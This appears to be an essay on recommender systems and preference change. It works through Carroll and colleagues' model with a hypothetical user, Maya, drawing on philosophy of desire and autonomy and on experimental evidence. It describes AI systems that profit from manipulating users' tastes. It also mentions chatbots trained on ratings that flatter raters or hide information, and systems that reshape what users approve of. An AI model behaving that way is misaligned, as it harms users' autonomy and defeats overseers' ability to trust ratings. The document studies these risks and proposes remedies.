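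Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that Parfit's addiction case makes sense. He finds it hard to imagine someone who still strongly wants an injection while getting it but feels no pleasure. Parfit holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. But if the injections are pleasant, Heathwood argues, the drug is like a harmless food that you come to crave after a friend introduces you to it, and that you can always get. He compares the addict's regret to the guilt of someone whose severe religious upbringing turned her against innocent pleasures.

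This reply works well for wants that bring enjoyment. It works less well for someone who reaches for her phone on waking, finds what she wanted and feels hardly anything. Heathwood adds that such a craving is bad only if you run out of supplies, which cannot happen in Parfit's example. A media company can raise its prices, add advertisements or close, so a user who has come to want its product strongly has a less secure supply than Parfit's addict.

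The social theorist Jon Elster had raised the opposite problem a little earlier. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In his chapter *Sour grapes*, first published in 1982, Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice when people tend to adjust their wants to what they can have. If we judge by the fox's wants, he loses nothing when someone keeps him away from the grapes, but he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't get them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation and contrasts it with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains her own desires, as a Stoic might.

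A system that counts satisfied wants scores better when a person gains a want that is easy to satisfy, like the addict, or loses one that is hard to satisfy, like the fox. The jazz fans in Haupt's model, who hear pop because the system cannot reliably identify them, could stop wanting jazz in the same way the fox stopped wanting the grapes. If they no longer miss jazz after a year, the operator will not be able to tell from their ratings that anything went wrong.

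### Ten rounds of documentaries and outrage

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe the problem mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a machine that makes a series of choices. The model consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each situation, and a reward function that scores every step. The machine searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

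In the standard model, a single reward function represents what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can move her from one state to another. The same clip can therefore have different scores in different states, and someone has to decide which score counts. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function that the person could come to have.

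Suppose a service will show Maya ten items. A documentary is worth 6 to her, and a clip designed to provoke outrage is worth 4. After three outrage clips, her taste changes permanently, and each later one is worth 10 to her. Documentaries are still worth 6.

| Taste used for scoring | Ten outrage clips | Ten documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| Her taste at each moment | 3 × 4 + 7 × 10 = 82 | 60 |
| Her taste at the start | 10 × 4 = 40 | 60 |
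| Her taste at the end | 10 × 10 = 100 | 60 |

If the system scores each item by her taste when she sees it, shifting her taste scores 82 and leaving it alone scores 60. Shifting scores only 40 by her initial taste but 100 by her final taste, against 60 for leaving it alone in both cases. A system that considers only the next item never starts shifting her taste, because each time the item that would shift it scores 4 and the alternative scores 6.

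The result also depends on how far ahead the system plans. When items are scored by her taste at each moment, outrage totals 22 over four items and documentaries total 24. Over five items, outrage leads 32 to 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this effect for simple cases with two possible tastes and a one-way change between them. If the new taste allows a higher average reward, a system that scores by momentary taste and plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change.

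They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. The last column below applies each one to Maya, assuming her taste would not have changed without the service.

| Objective | How it scores a series of items | What Maya sees |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her taste at each moment | Outrage |
| Final reward | By her taste at the end | Outrage |
| Initial reward | By her taste at the start | Documentaries |
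| Natural shifts reward | By the tastes she would have had without the system | Documentaries |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her taste at each moment, but the system must leave the development of her tastes unchanged | Documentaries |
| Myopic reward | By her present taste, one item at a time | Documentaries |
| Privileged reward | By one taste that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
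| ParetoUD | By every taste she could have, none of which may rate the result below having no system | Depends on what she would do otherwise |

The two objectives that lead a system to choose outrage resemble methods already in use. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a recommender to maximise total engagement is close to optimising real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. They liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to optimising final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot trained this way can get high ratings by flattering the rater or hiding information from her.

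Initial reward seems safer because the system gains nothing by making Maya easier to please, but it can trap people in the tastes they start with. If she loved outrage when the service first measured her taste, the service would keep showing it to her even if she later lost interest. Initial reward can also push someone away from his initial tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that scores everything by his initial ambition will urge him to become a poet and keep him at it while he is miserable.

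Constrained real-time reward avoids these faults, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

ParetoUD is their own attempt to allow some influence. It accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as having no system at all by the standards of every taste the person could have. Among the policies that pass, it rejects any that could be improved by one taste's standards without becoming worse by another's. Suppose Maya would watch ten documentaries without the system, for a total of 60. Replacing one with an outrage clip lowers the total to 58 by her initial taste, so ParetoUD forbids the replacement.

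Now suppose her outside option is worth only 5 a round by either taste, or 50 in total. A mix of five outrage clips and five documentaries scores exactly 50 by her initial taste and 80 by her changed one, so the rule allows it, even though three outrage clips are enough to change her taste. Carroll and colleagues worry more about the opposite problem, that the rule will allow only inaction when possible tastes disagree sharply.

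### Outrage or opera

If the service offers Maya opera recordings instead of outrage clips, and opera is worth 4 to her at first and 10 after she has heard three, all the totals stay the same. A system with any of the objectives that led it to make her an outrage addict would now introduce her to opera, and one with any of the objectives that led it to protect her from outrage would keep opera from her. Most people would want a system to treat the two cases differently, but these objectives use only the numbers, which are identical in both.

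Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an example about conspiracy theories. Changing the details of the example while keeping its mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable, so the structure alone may not determine which objective is right. Privileged reward could distinguish encouraging a taste for opera from encouraging a taste for outrage, but only because the designer had already decided which taste was better.

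If outrage makes Maya anxious, the 10 overstates its value to her, and if it leads her to treat her neighbours badly, the 10 ignores the harm to them. But if she really does enjoy outrage that much and it harms nobody, a hedonist would have no reason to prefer opera, though an objective-list theorist might if the list includes the appreciation of beauty.

How the change happens may also matter. Maya could come to love opera by learning to hear what was already in the music. The outrage clips might work by convincing her of falsehoods about people she has never met. But a clip that made her angry by truthfully reporting an injustice would be more like the opera.

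In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Before Maya knows opera well, she can't tell what it would be like to love it, so her initial 4 is a poor guide. But her later 10 reflects tastes that the exposure helped to create.

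In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people making such choices should combine the values of their past, present and future selves, weighting each. A simplified version for Maya would use only her initial and changed tastes. If the changed taste has weight w, ten operas score 40(1 − w) + 100w, and ten documentaries still score 60. Opera scores higher if w is more than a third. She could reasonably give that much weight to a self who loves opera and less to a self who loves being angry, but she would need some basis other than the totals for choosing the weights.

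Heathwood discusses a more extreme change, in which a billionaire offers you a life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with new friends and a career that doesn't interest you. You can never go back, but a pill will gradually make you want all of it and stop you from missing your old life. More of your desires will be satisfied than if you stay, and Heathwood accepts that you would be better off. The alternative is to judge every possible life by the desires you have now, which implies that trying an unfamiliar cuisine would be bad for you even if you would love it. But he wouldn't take the offer himself, and he doesn't think refusing is irrational.

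If people can reasonably turn down a life that would satisfy them more, an operator can't justify changing Maya just by predicting that she will be glad later. Paul and Pettigrew write mainly about people choosing for themselves, whereas on a feed the operator makes the choice and earns money from the result.

### Restraining the system

The simplest remedy is to have the system consider only the next item. It then has no incentive to use three rounds to change Maya's taste, though it might still do so by accident. If outrage clips were worth 7 to her from the start, the system would show them because 7 is more than 6, and after three of them her taste would change.

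Shortsighted systems also encourage clickbait, because a misleading headline wins a click now but loses the reader's trust later. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored systems that plan further ahead.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is shortsighted. Suppose an operator tests two versions of Maya's service for ten rounds each and keeps the one with the higher score. Neither version plans ahead, but one happens to begin with three outrage clips and then shows her whatever she likes best. That version wins by 82 to 60, so the testing process has selected for a change in taste even though the software itself is still shortsighted.

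A second approach lets the system plan ahead but penalises it for moving people's tastes in unusual directions. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compare the tastes users develop under a recommender with both their initial tastes and those they would develop if it showed them items at random. They call the changes under random recommendations natural preference shifts. The system loses points for showing items that users would not have enjoyed with either of these other sets of tastes.

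The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, whose real tastes they could observe. These users gradually adjusted their tastes to suit what they expected to see, and some tastes made their choices more predictable, which made them easier to engage. One recommender optimised only for the next choice. Others were trained with reinforcement learning to maximise their total score over a whole series of choices. The researchers then scored the users' choices in three ways.

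| Tastes used for scoring | Next choice only, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system without a penalty produced the most engagement, but it changed users' tastes so much that the items they picked scored slightly below zero by their initial tastes. With the penalty, users did much better by their initial tastes. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The gains in the lower two rows are partly to be expected, because the penalised system was trained to raise those scores.

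An operator can't see users' tastes directly, so the researchers trained a model to infer them from 7,500 records of what simulated users saw and chose. The more impressive result is that a penalised system trained on that model's predictions did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves. But the researchers assumed they knew how tastes lead to choices, and designed the simulation so that a long-term system would act on its incentive to shift tastes. They acknowledge that real people may be more complicated.

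Random recommendations are an odd standard of what is natural. In the simulation, users' tastes also moved under the random feed, away from where the other systems had pushed them. On a real platform, a random feed would reflect whatever people uploaded. If most of it was outrage, a growing taste for outrage would count as natural. The penalty also discourages a system from introducing Maya to opera if she wouldn't have come across it by chance. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, because they can't list every safe one.

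Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt try to remove the incentive itself. According to Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, the proposal traces the causal path that runs through a person's preferences and stops the system from using that path to reach its goal. A clip can affect how long Maya watches directly, or by changing her taste so that later clips appeal to her more. The system would get credit only for the direct effect. In the ten-round example, it would score the outrage clips as though her taste had never changed, so they would get 40 against 60 for the documentaries, and it would choose the documentaries.

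The system could still change her taste as a side effect. If outrage clips started at 7, they would score 70 without any change in her taste, so the system would show them and her taste would shift. The system wouldn't have aimed for that shift, but its objective wouldn't penalize it. The designer also has to estimate how her taste would have developed without the system, the same difficulty that led Carroll and colleagues to use a random feed.

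Ashton and Franklin object that all these methods ignore what the user thinks of the change. Some people are glad of a shift that a recommender caused. They argue that a system has to learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences, to tell welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. One of the paper's two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them.

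This is the first remedy that can distinguish opera from outrage without the designer ranking them. If Maya would like to love opera and doesn't want to become an angrier person, the two cases differ even though their totals are the same. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't explicitly represent such preferences.

People can also have preferences about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these preference-change preferences. Maya might be happy to come to love opera by listening to it with some explanation, but object if the service made her love it by playing arias faintly under her favourite comedies.

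Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something it predicts will change a user's preferences. They compare this to film classification, which warns people what a film contains before they watch it. A recommender could also show a user what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her confirm or reject it. If she rejects it, the system can treat the viewing that led to the inference as an anomaly.

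Consent of this kind requires the system to predict how an item will affect a person, and Carroll and colleagues have shown such prediction only in simulation. A service could hardly ask Maya about each of two hundred clips, because a single clip would rarely change her noticeably. It would have to ask about the overall direction of change, for example by telling her that people who watch a lot of these clips tend to want more of them.

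Her answer should not always be decisive either. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. The man whose parents taught him that entertainment is idleness has a meta-preference against comedy, and a system that deferred to it would leave him lonely most evenings.

A recommender could also work on the meta-preferences themselves. Ashton and Franklin admit that it might change these first, then change the ordinary preferences with the user's apparent permission, and they don't know how easy this would be. A feed could spend a month showing Maya clips in which angry people are the only brave ones, and then ask whether she would like to care more about politics. Ashton and Franklin cite Pettigrew for the view that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, which would make this slower, though not impossible.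 (Whether a person's reflection can be shaped in this way is a central difficulty for reflective endorsement.)

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences as they act, use tools and answer questions. Even asking someone what she prefers can affect the answer. They therefore think it is a mistake to look for a system that leaves preferences alone, and they propose governing how preferences develop over time. They want changes to stay coherent, rest on sound beliefs, have the person's approval on reflection and leave her more capable, with manipulation kept within bounds.

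That list would rule out outrage built on falsehoods. It would be harder to apply to a user whose anger is well informed and consistent, and who is proud of it, but who had no interest in politics until a feed kept showing her political content because she watched it. Designers would still have to decide how much weight to give each standard when the standards conflict.

### What experiments show about taste, belief and habit

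A system can have an incentive to change people without having much power to do so. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. Measuring it is difficult partly because researchers use "preference" to mean several things. In the 2024 model, Maya's cognitive state includes everything that affects her evaluations, so her evaluation of an outrage clip could rise from 4 to 10 for very different reasons.

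She might come to enjoy the clips more, which would be a change in taste. She might come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that they keep her informed about a threat. Or she might open them out of habit while enjoying them no more than before, in which case the 10 would measure how readily she watches, not what she gets from it. Correcting a false belief could undo the second kind of change, and a short delay before each clip might weaken the habit, but neither would do much to change a taste.

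Some of the most controlled evidence comes from experiments on what Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues call "preference pollution" in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. Many services show a user a predicted rating, such as four stars out of five, and later ask for her own. The researchers raised or lowered the predictions, then asked people to rate what they had just watched or heard. Changing the prediction by one star moved people's ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This happened with films, television programmes, songs and jokes.

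Predicted ratings also affected what people would pay for digital songs. When participants named their own price, a predicted rating one star higher raised it by almost 20 per cent. The effect remained when participants had to listen to a sample first, so they weren't just using the rating to guess what the song was like.

This is a problem for operators, who use ratings to check their predictions. Suppose a listener would have given a song three stars, but the service predicts four. At the average effect, she gives it 3.35. The service records an error of 0.65 stars when the real error was a full star, so it looks more accurate than it is. It then trains on the inflated rating.

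It is less clear that the listener's taste has changed. She may take the prediction as evidence of the song's quality, or use it as a starting point when she turns a vague feeling into a number. Adomavicius and colleagues report that little research has examined whether the effect lasts even a day. They also found no discernible effect when people saw a list of recommendations without predicted ratings. Feeds of short clips usually don't display such ratings, so these results provide little evidence about how those feeds affect their users.

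The evidence for habit is better. Allcott and colleagues paid people to cut their use of social media, and those people were still using it less weeks after the payments ended. But the payments changed how much people used the apps, not what the apps showed, so the result is about the habit of opening them, whatever they contain.

In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues published four experiments on whether video recommendations change political opinions. Nearly 9,000 participants used a site that resembled YouTube and offered real YouTube videos. The researchers showed some people balanced recommendations and others recommendations slanted towards one political side. Even heavily slanted recommendations had limited effects on people's views about policy. The exposure was short, so the experiments can't rule out slow changes over months of use.

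In 2023, Germain Gauthier and co-authors ran a longer experiment on X itself, randomly assigning active users in the United States to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had used the chronological feed before, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, including views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. It did not significantly change which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

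Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and co-authors found a likely reason. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after returning to the chronological feed. Part of the algorithm's influence therefore lasted through the accounts people followed, which would have kept shaping what they saw even if their tastes had stayed the same.

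The two experiments are compatible. One used brief sessions on an unfamiliar site, while the other lasted weeks and changed a feed people already used, during which time they built up a list of accounts to follow. Both mainly measured opinions, and neither shows that a feed can make people enjoy something much more than they used to, as happens to Maya after three outrage clips.

Some people's preferences are probably easier to change than others'. Kanwal and Tran report that making a choice is most likely to change a person's preferences when those preferences start out weak or uncertain. A feed might therefore influence someone hearing opera for the first time more than someone who has disliked it for thirty years.

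To detect a change in taste, researchers could show a random group of users more of one kind of item for a few months and then stop. Once habits had had time to fade, they could let all users choose freely outside the feed and ask how much they enjoyed their choices. They would also need to ask what users believed about the items. Someone who still chose outrage clips because she thought they were the only honest source of news might have the same tastes as before.

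## Reflective endorsement as the test of which preferences count

Even if researchers could show that a feed had changed what someone enjoys, they would still need a way to tell good changes from bad ones. One proposal is to use what philosophers call reflective endorsement. A preference counts if the person approves of it on reflection, and an influence on her is acceptable if she approves of that too. A designer could then leave each user to decide whether opera is better than outrage. But a user's approval could apply to several different things, and the feed may have affected the judgement she uses to evaluate it.

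### Four things Maya might endorse

Suppose that for several months an app shows Maya clips about running, and she takes it up. If someone asks whether she is happy about this, they could be asking about a particular clip (the item), her desire to run (the want), how the app led her to want it (the process), or the app's rule for choosing what to show people (the policy). She could reasonably give different answers depending on which they mean.

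| Object | Question | Maya's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Was this clip worth watching? | Yes, it taught her how to avoid a knee injury |
| Want | Is she glad that she wants to run? | Yes, she sleeps better and likes the company |
| Process | Is she content with how she came to want it? | No, the early clips worked by making her ashamed of her body |
| Policy | Does she approve of the rule that chose the clips? | No, it sent the same clips to her cousin, who has an eating disorder |

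Maya may also think a clip is brilliant and still wish she didn't want clips at one in the morning. She may approve of a rule that gives one place in ten to unfamiliar music, but dislike today's piece.

Her remark that she would rather have slept does not answer any of these questions. She regrets what she did that evening, but she may be happy to be someone who likes short clips and may have no complaint about the app. An operator could not tell from the remark whether she rejects the whole service.

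Approving a policy also means approving what it would do in situations that have not happened yet. A rule that shows Maya whatever will keep her watching longest might give her an excellent evening when she is cheerful. She can be glad of that evening and still reject the rule because of what it would do on a night when she has spoken to nobody.

### What she says and what she would say

If someone asks Maya next week whether she is glad to have a taste the app gave her, her answer is her actual endorsement. Her idealised endorsement is the answer she would give if she knew the relevant facts and was thinking clearly. Suppose the app gave her a taste for clips about sleep supplements, and she is glad because she believes the supplements work. If they don't work, she endorses the taste now but probably wouldn't if she knew that.

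Anyone can find out what Maya actually endorses by asking her, and the answer is her own view, even if she is badly informed. Idealised endorsement corrects her errors, but nobody has observed it, so anyone who relies on it has to estimate what an improved Maya would say. An operator could train a model to predict what she will say next week and check the prediction a week later, but it could not check a prediction of what she would say with perfect information.

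### Addicts, therapy and an ideal adviser

Much of the modern discussion starts from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or lack some desire a second-order desire. Occasionally someone wants a desire only to find out what it is like. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand them, but does not want to take the drug. More often, a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

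Frankfurt describes three people addicted to the same drug. The first hates his addiction and struggles against it but fails. Because he wants to act on his desire to abstain, he can say that the craving makes him take the drug against his will. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires he acts on. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. On Frankfurt's account, this third addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not stop.

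If Maya wants her desire for sleep to prevail at one in the morning, she is a mild version of the unwilling addict. On many other evenings she is probably closer to the wanton, since few people have a view about their desire to watch one cookery clip rather than another. Frankfurt wanted to explain what makes someone a person and what makes her will free, not to propose a test of which desires a media company should satisfy. He also allows that someone may form a second-order volition without serious thought, so a test based on his account would need a further requirement.

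In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the relevant information available to her, without any appeal to values. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. For example, a woman who has disliked all opera since a school trip, when she had a fever and sat behind a pillar, would remind herself how untypical that evening was whenever the dislike arose. The dislike is irrational in Brandt's sense if it fades and rational if it persists.

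The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that this procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, rather than rational desires from irrational ones. The procedure also doesn't test whether the person approves of the desire. The woman's dislike of opera might survive every reminder even though she still wished it would go away.

Peter Railton's theory makes Maya's approval part of the test again. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes his definition, on which a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self acts as an adviser to the actual one. Shemmer shows why this matters by imagining an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned advanced mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's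 wish to tackle a hard problem tells us little about what would be good for the labourer, so Railton asks what the informed self would want if he were in the labourer's position. A Maya who knew every opera might likewise long to hear five hours of Wagner, but she might want the actual Maya, who has never heard any opera and starts work at eight, to listen to one aria and go to bed early.

### The case for letting people correct themselves

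Imagine that Maya and her neighbour both watch clips from eleven until one. Maya has to get up at seven and wishes she had stopped earlier. The neighbour has just finished a late shift, can sleep until ten, and has looked forward to these two hours all day. A system that relies only on viewing behaviour will keep both of them watching. One that treats late-night viewing as harmful will try to get both to stop. A system that used their reflective endorsement could help Maya stop and let her neighbour continue, because it would defer to each viewer's own judgment about her watching.

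The best argument for the standard is that it allows Maya's momentary wants to be mistaken, but the correction comes from her and not from someone else's idea of a good life. Loeb (1995) thinks philosophers should abandon theories based on full information, but traces their appeal to the thoughts that a person's good must have some connection with her own motivations and that her desires improve when she is better informed.

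Asking a person for her judgement can also uncover objections that a ranking of her desires would miss. Charles Taylor (1976), in *Responsibility for Self*, distinguishes weighing desires by how well they fit together from judging some to be unworthy. Maya might turn down an outrage clip because she would lose half an hour's sleep, in which case she could happily watch it on Saturday. Or she might think it contemptible to enjoy a stranger's humiliation, in which case she would object to watching it at any time.

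In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) uses these ideas to criticise how feeds learn. Brown argues that because watch time does not show why someone watched, recommenders by design encourage a mismatch between what people do and the desires they endorse.

This ambiguity makes behaviour poor evidence of endorsement in any single case, but it does not establish how often inferences from behaviour are wrong. If nine in ten people who stop at a video are glad to see more like it, the system will usually be right, although it cannot identify the people it got wrong.

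### Why should the higher-order want win?

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) asks why second-order volitions should have any special authority, since they are only more desires. Suppose Maya wants to watch another clip, wants not to act on that desire, and also wishes she cared less about resisting it. If a desire has authority over the desires it is about, her wish to care less should settle the matter. But she might disapprove of that wish too, and the distinction between higher and lower orders gives no reason to stop at any particular level.

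Frankfurt anticipated this, saying that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question to ask. Watson finds this unhelpful. If being decisive only means refusing to consider still higher orders, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment itself gives the desire its authority, the higher-order desires do not, and someone could commit herself directly to a course of action without them.

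Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but he sees nothing good in doing so. A person's values, he thinks, are the principles and aims that she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as part of a good and defensible life. When people deliberate, they usually ask what is worth doing rather than which of their desires they approve of. So it would make more sense to ask Maya how she would like to spend her Thursday evenings than how she feels about her desire for clips.

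On this account, Maya's values need not be serious. Watson points out that we value some activities only because we have an appetite for them. Someone who lost all interest in food could get her nutrients from capsules, but she would have lost something worth having. Maya may likewise value silly comedy because it makes her laugh, and she would be sorry to stop finding it funny.

A critic could ask why a person's values should have authority. Watson replies that a person can reject some of her values from the standpoint of others, but if she steps back from all of them at once, she has no standpoint from which to judge. That stops the regress, but it doesn't show that her standpoint is good or that she acquired it fairly. The case for giving it weight is the same as for considered preferences, which usually take more into account than momentary wants.

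### Doubts about the fully informed self

Other critics doubt that there is any fact about what a fully informed person would want. In his objection to Brandt's theory, Velleman (1988) argues that the same facts can affect a person differently depending on how they are presented. Maya might read that short nights slow reactions, or she might watch footage of herself stepping into the road after a short night without noticing a bicycle. Both are accurate, but the footage might put her off late viewing for good while the sentence leaves her unmoved. If so, there may be no single set of desires that she would have if she were fully informed.

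David Sobel and Connie Rosati argue that the idea of full information is incoherent. As Shemmer summarises their objection, someone comparing every life open to her would have to know how each one feels from the inside, and some points of view exclude others. Once Maya has known an aria for forty years, for example, she can no longer hear it as a newcomer does.

Rosati adds that the actual person might not see why she should listen to her informed self, who may have changed so much that she seems to be somebody else. Shemmer describes an informed self who has had a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and who wants his actual self to convert too. The actual self has no good reason to obey. Rosati thinks an informed self could still have authority if it addressed the concerns that made the person want a wider view in the first place.

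The adviser must also want things for the right reasons. A man may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, but only for his own convenience. Shemmer says we can't just require the adviser to be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting what is good for the person, and that is what the adviser was supposed to tell us. He suggests instead that the advice must be justifiable, at least in principle, to the actual person or to someone she reasonably trusts.

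Shemmer thinks the resulting theory still clashes with ordinary ideas of well-being. But his requirement would be sensible to impose on a company that claims to know what Maya would want if she were wiser. If the company cannot explain its conclusion to her, or to a friend or doctor she trusts, she has no reason to accept that conclusion as her own.

Loeb objects that all these theories take a causal approach. They rely on what a person would want after receiving the information, but information can produce desires without giving a reason for them. Someone who vividly imagined the contents of her stomach might lose her appetite without learning any reason to skip dinner.

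These objections are serious for a theory that defines a person's good by what a perfect version of her would want. They matter less if the aim is only to correct particular mistakes. To find out whether Maya approves of her taste for supplement clips, someone can tell her that the supplements don't work and ask her again. She doesn't need to live every possible life first, and the answer comes from her rather than from a guess about what a perfect, very different version of her would say.

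Velleman's problem remains on a smaller scale, because someone must decide what to tell Maya and how. Presenting the facts in several fair ways would partly address this. If she gives the same answer each time, it probably reflects her own judgement, but if her answer changes with the wording, it is weak evidence of what she endorses.

### Approval under pressure

People can also be wrong about what they endorse. Frankfurt concedes that people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires as much as about their first-order ones. Watson notes that a desire may colour a person's judgement, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only while the desire lasts. At one in the morning, Maya may sincerely think she deserves another hour after the week she has had, although she did not think so at dinner and will not think so at breakfast. After a long session, she may be tempted to decide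 that she learned a lot because that is more comfortable than admitting she wasted the evening.

Social pressure can have the opposite effect. Someone whose colleagues ask what she would like to see more of may say climate policy when she wants football, and may even believe her answer. Brown accepts that people form some of their second-order desires only when a question prompts them to. He imagines a woman who became a lawyer to please her parents and realises that she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in that job. The colleague's question helped her, but a question from a disapproving parent might have led her to a different view.

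The man whose parents taught him that entertainment is idleness shows how strongly this pressure can affect someone. He sincerely says he disapproves of his wish to watch comedy. On Watson's account, a person brought up to think that divorce is always wicked may still feel guilty about the idea when she no longer sees any reason to stay married. She may describe her guilt in terms of values, but it does not express her present judgement. If the man is like her, his disapproval is a habit of feeling, and he may drop it when someone asks what is wrong with watching an hour of comedy.

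But he may have thought the matter through and still believe that entertainment is worthless. Watson contrasts a man who considers his sexual desires the work of the devil with a celibate who sees the value of sex but thinks a life without it will fulfil him more. A user who gives up comedy for Lent likewise knows she is giving up something of value, and it would be presumptuous to treat her restraint as a symptom of her upbringing. Someone who sees no loss at all is a harder case. On Watson's theory, his disapproval expresses his values if it is a considered judgement, and only facts he has overlooked, or something about how he acquired those values, could give him a reason to reconsider.

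Outsiders should therefore be slow to decide that someone's stated approval is not really hers. They can give her answer more weight if she repeats it in private weeks later and can support it with reasons she still accepts when nobody is judging her.

### When the feed shapes the reflection

These precautions assume that Maya's judgement is independent enough of the feed to check it. Frankfurt briefly considers a willing addict whose addiction was deliberately caused by someone else. He says both people may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for turning on a light. We can therefore blame the person who caused the addiction, but the addict still takes the drug freely, and his approval of the craving still counts as his own.

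Alfred Mele's case of Ann and Beth is a more direct challenge. Ann is a philosopher who works exceptionally long hours because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of careful thought, to make room for other things. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, wholeheartedly endorses her new life. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous in her devotion to work and Beth is not, although they now share the same values and endorse them equally.

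If Mele is right, we can't tell whether someone is autonomous only from what she now approves of. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, report that theories based on reflective endorsement usually accept the awkward verdict that someone like Beth is autonomous. A defender of that verdict could say that nobody chooses the influences that form her, and that Ann had parents and teachers too. Bonicalzi and colleagues acknowledge that theories which look at a person's history have trouble drawing a non-arbitrary line between causes that undermine autonomy and those that are a normal part of growing up. Mele answers that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values, whereas Ann was able to use hers.

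A feed could influence Maya's judgement, though it has much less power than Mele's brainwashers and she can still argue with friends and read other things. Making her approval part of the system's target might reward it for doing so. In the ten-round example, outrage clips were worth 4 to Maya at first and 10 after she had seen three, while documentaries were always worth 6. Suppose the system gets credit for an item only if she approves of wanting it. She disapproves of wanting outrage, so the first three outrage clips score nothing. But suppose three more clips, worth 2 each and of a kind she has no objection to wanting, would persuade her that only angry people are brave. Each outrage clip after that would score the full 10.

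Documentaries win by 78 to 76 over 13 items, but outrage wins by 86 to 84 over 14. Without the approval requirement, outrage overtook documentaries after five items. The requirement therefore protects Maya from a system that plans a short way ahead, but it rewards one that plans further ahead for changing what she approves of as well as her taste.

John Christman (1991) tries to deal with such cases by looking at how a desire developed. Roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. She need not have chosen the influence, which matters because people rarely choose what forms their tastes. Maya's desire to run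 fails this test if she would have resisted clips that worked by shaming her. A love of opera that she acquired from recordings and good explanations would probably pass.

The test does not specify which version of the person should judge. Beth would have fought the brainwashing beforehand, but afterwards she may be grateful for it. Under Christman's requirements, her gratitude does not count if the brainwashing damaged her ability to reflect. A more skilful brainwasher might leave her reasoning intact and change only the values she reasons from. A feed that gradually altered someone's judgement would be more like this second case.

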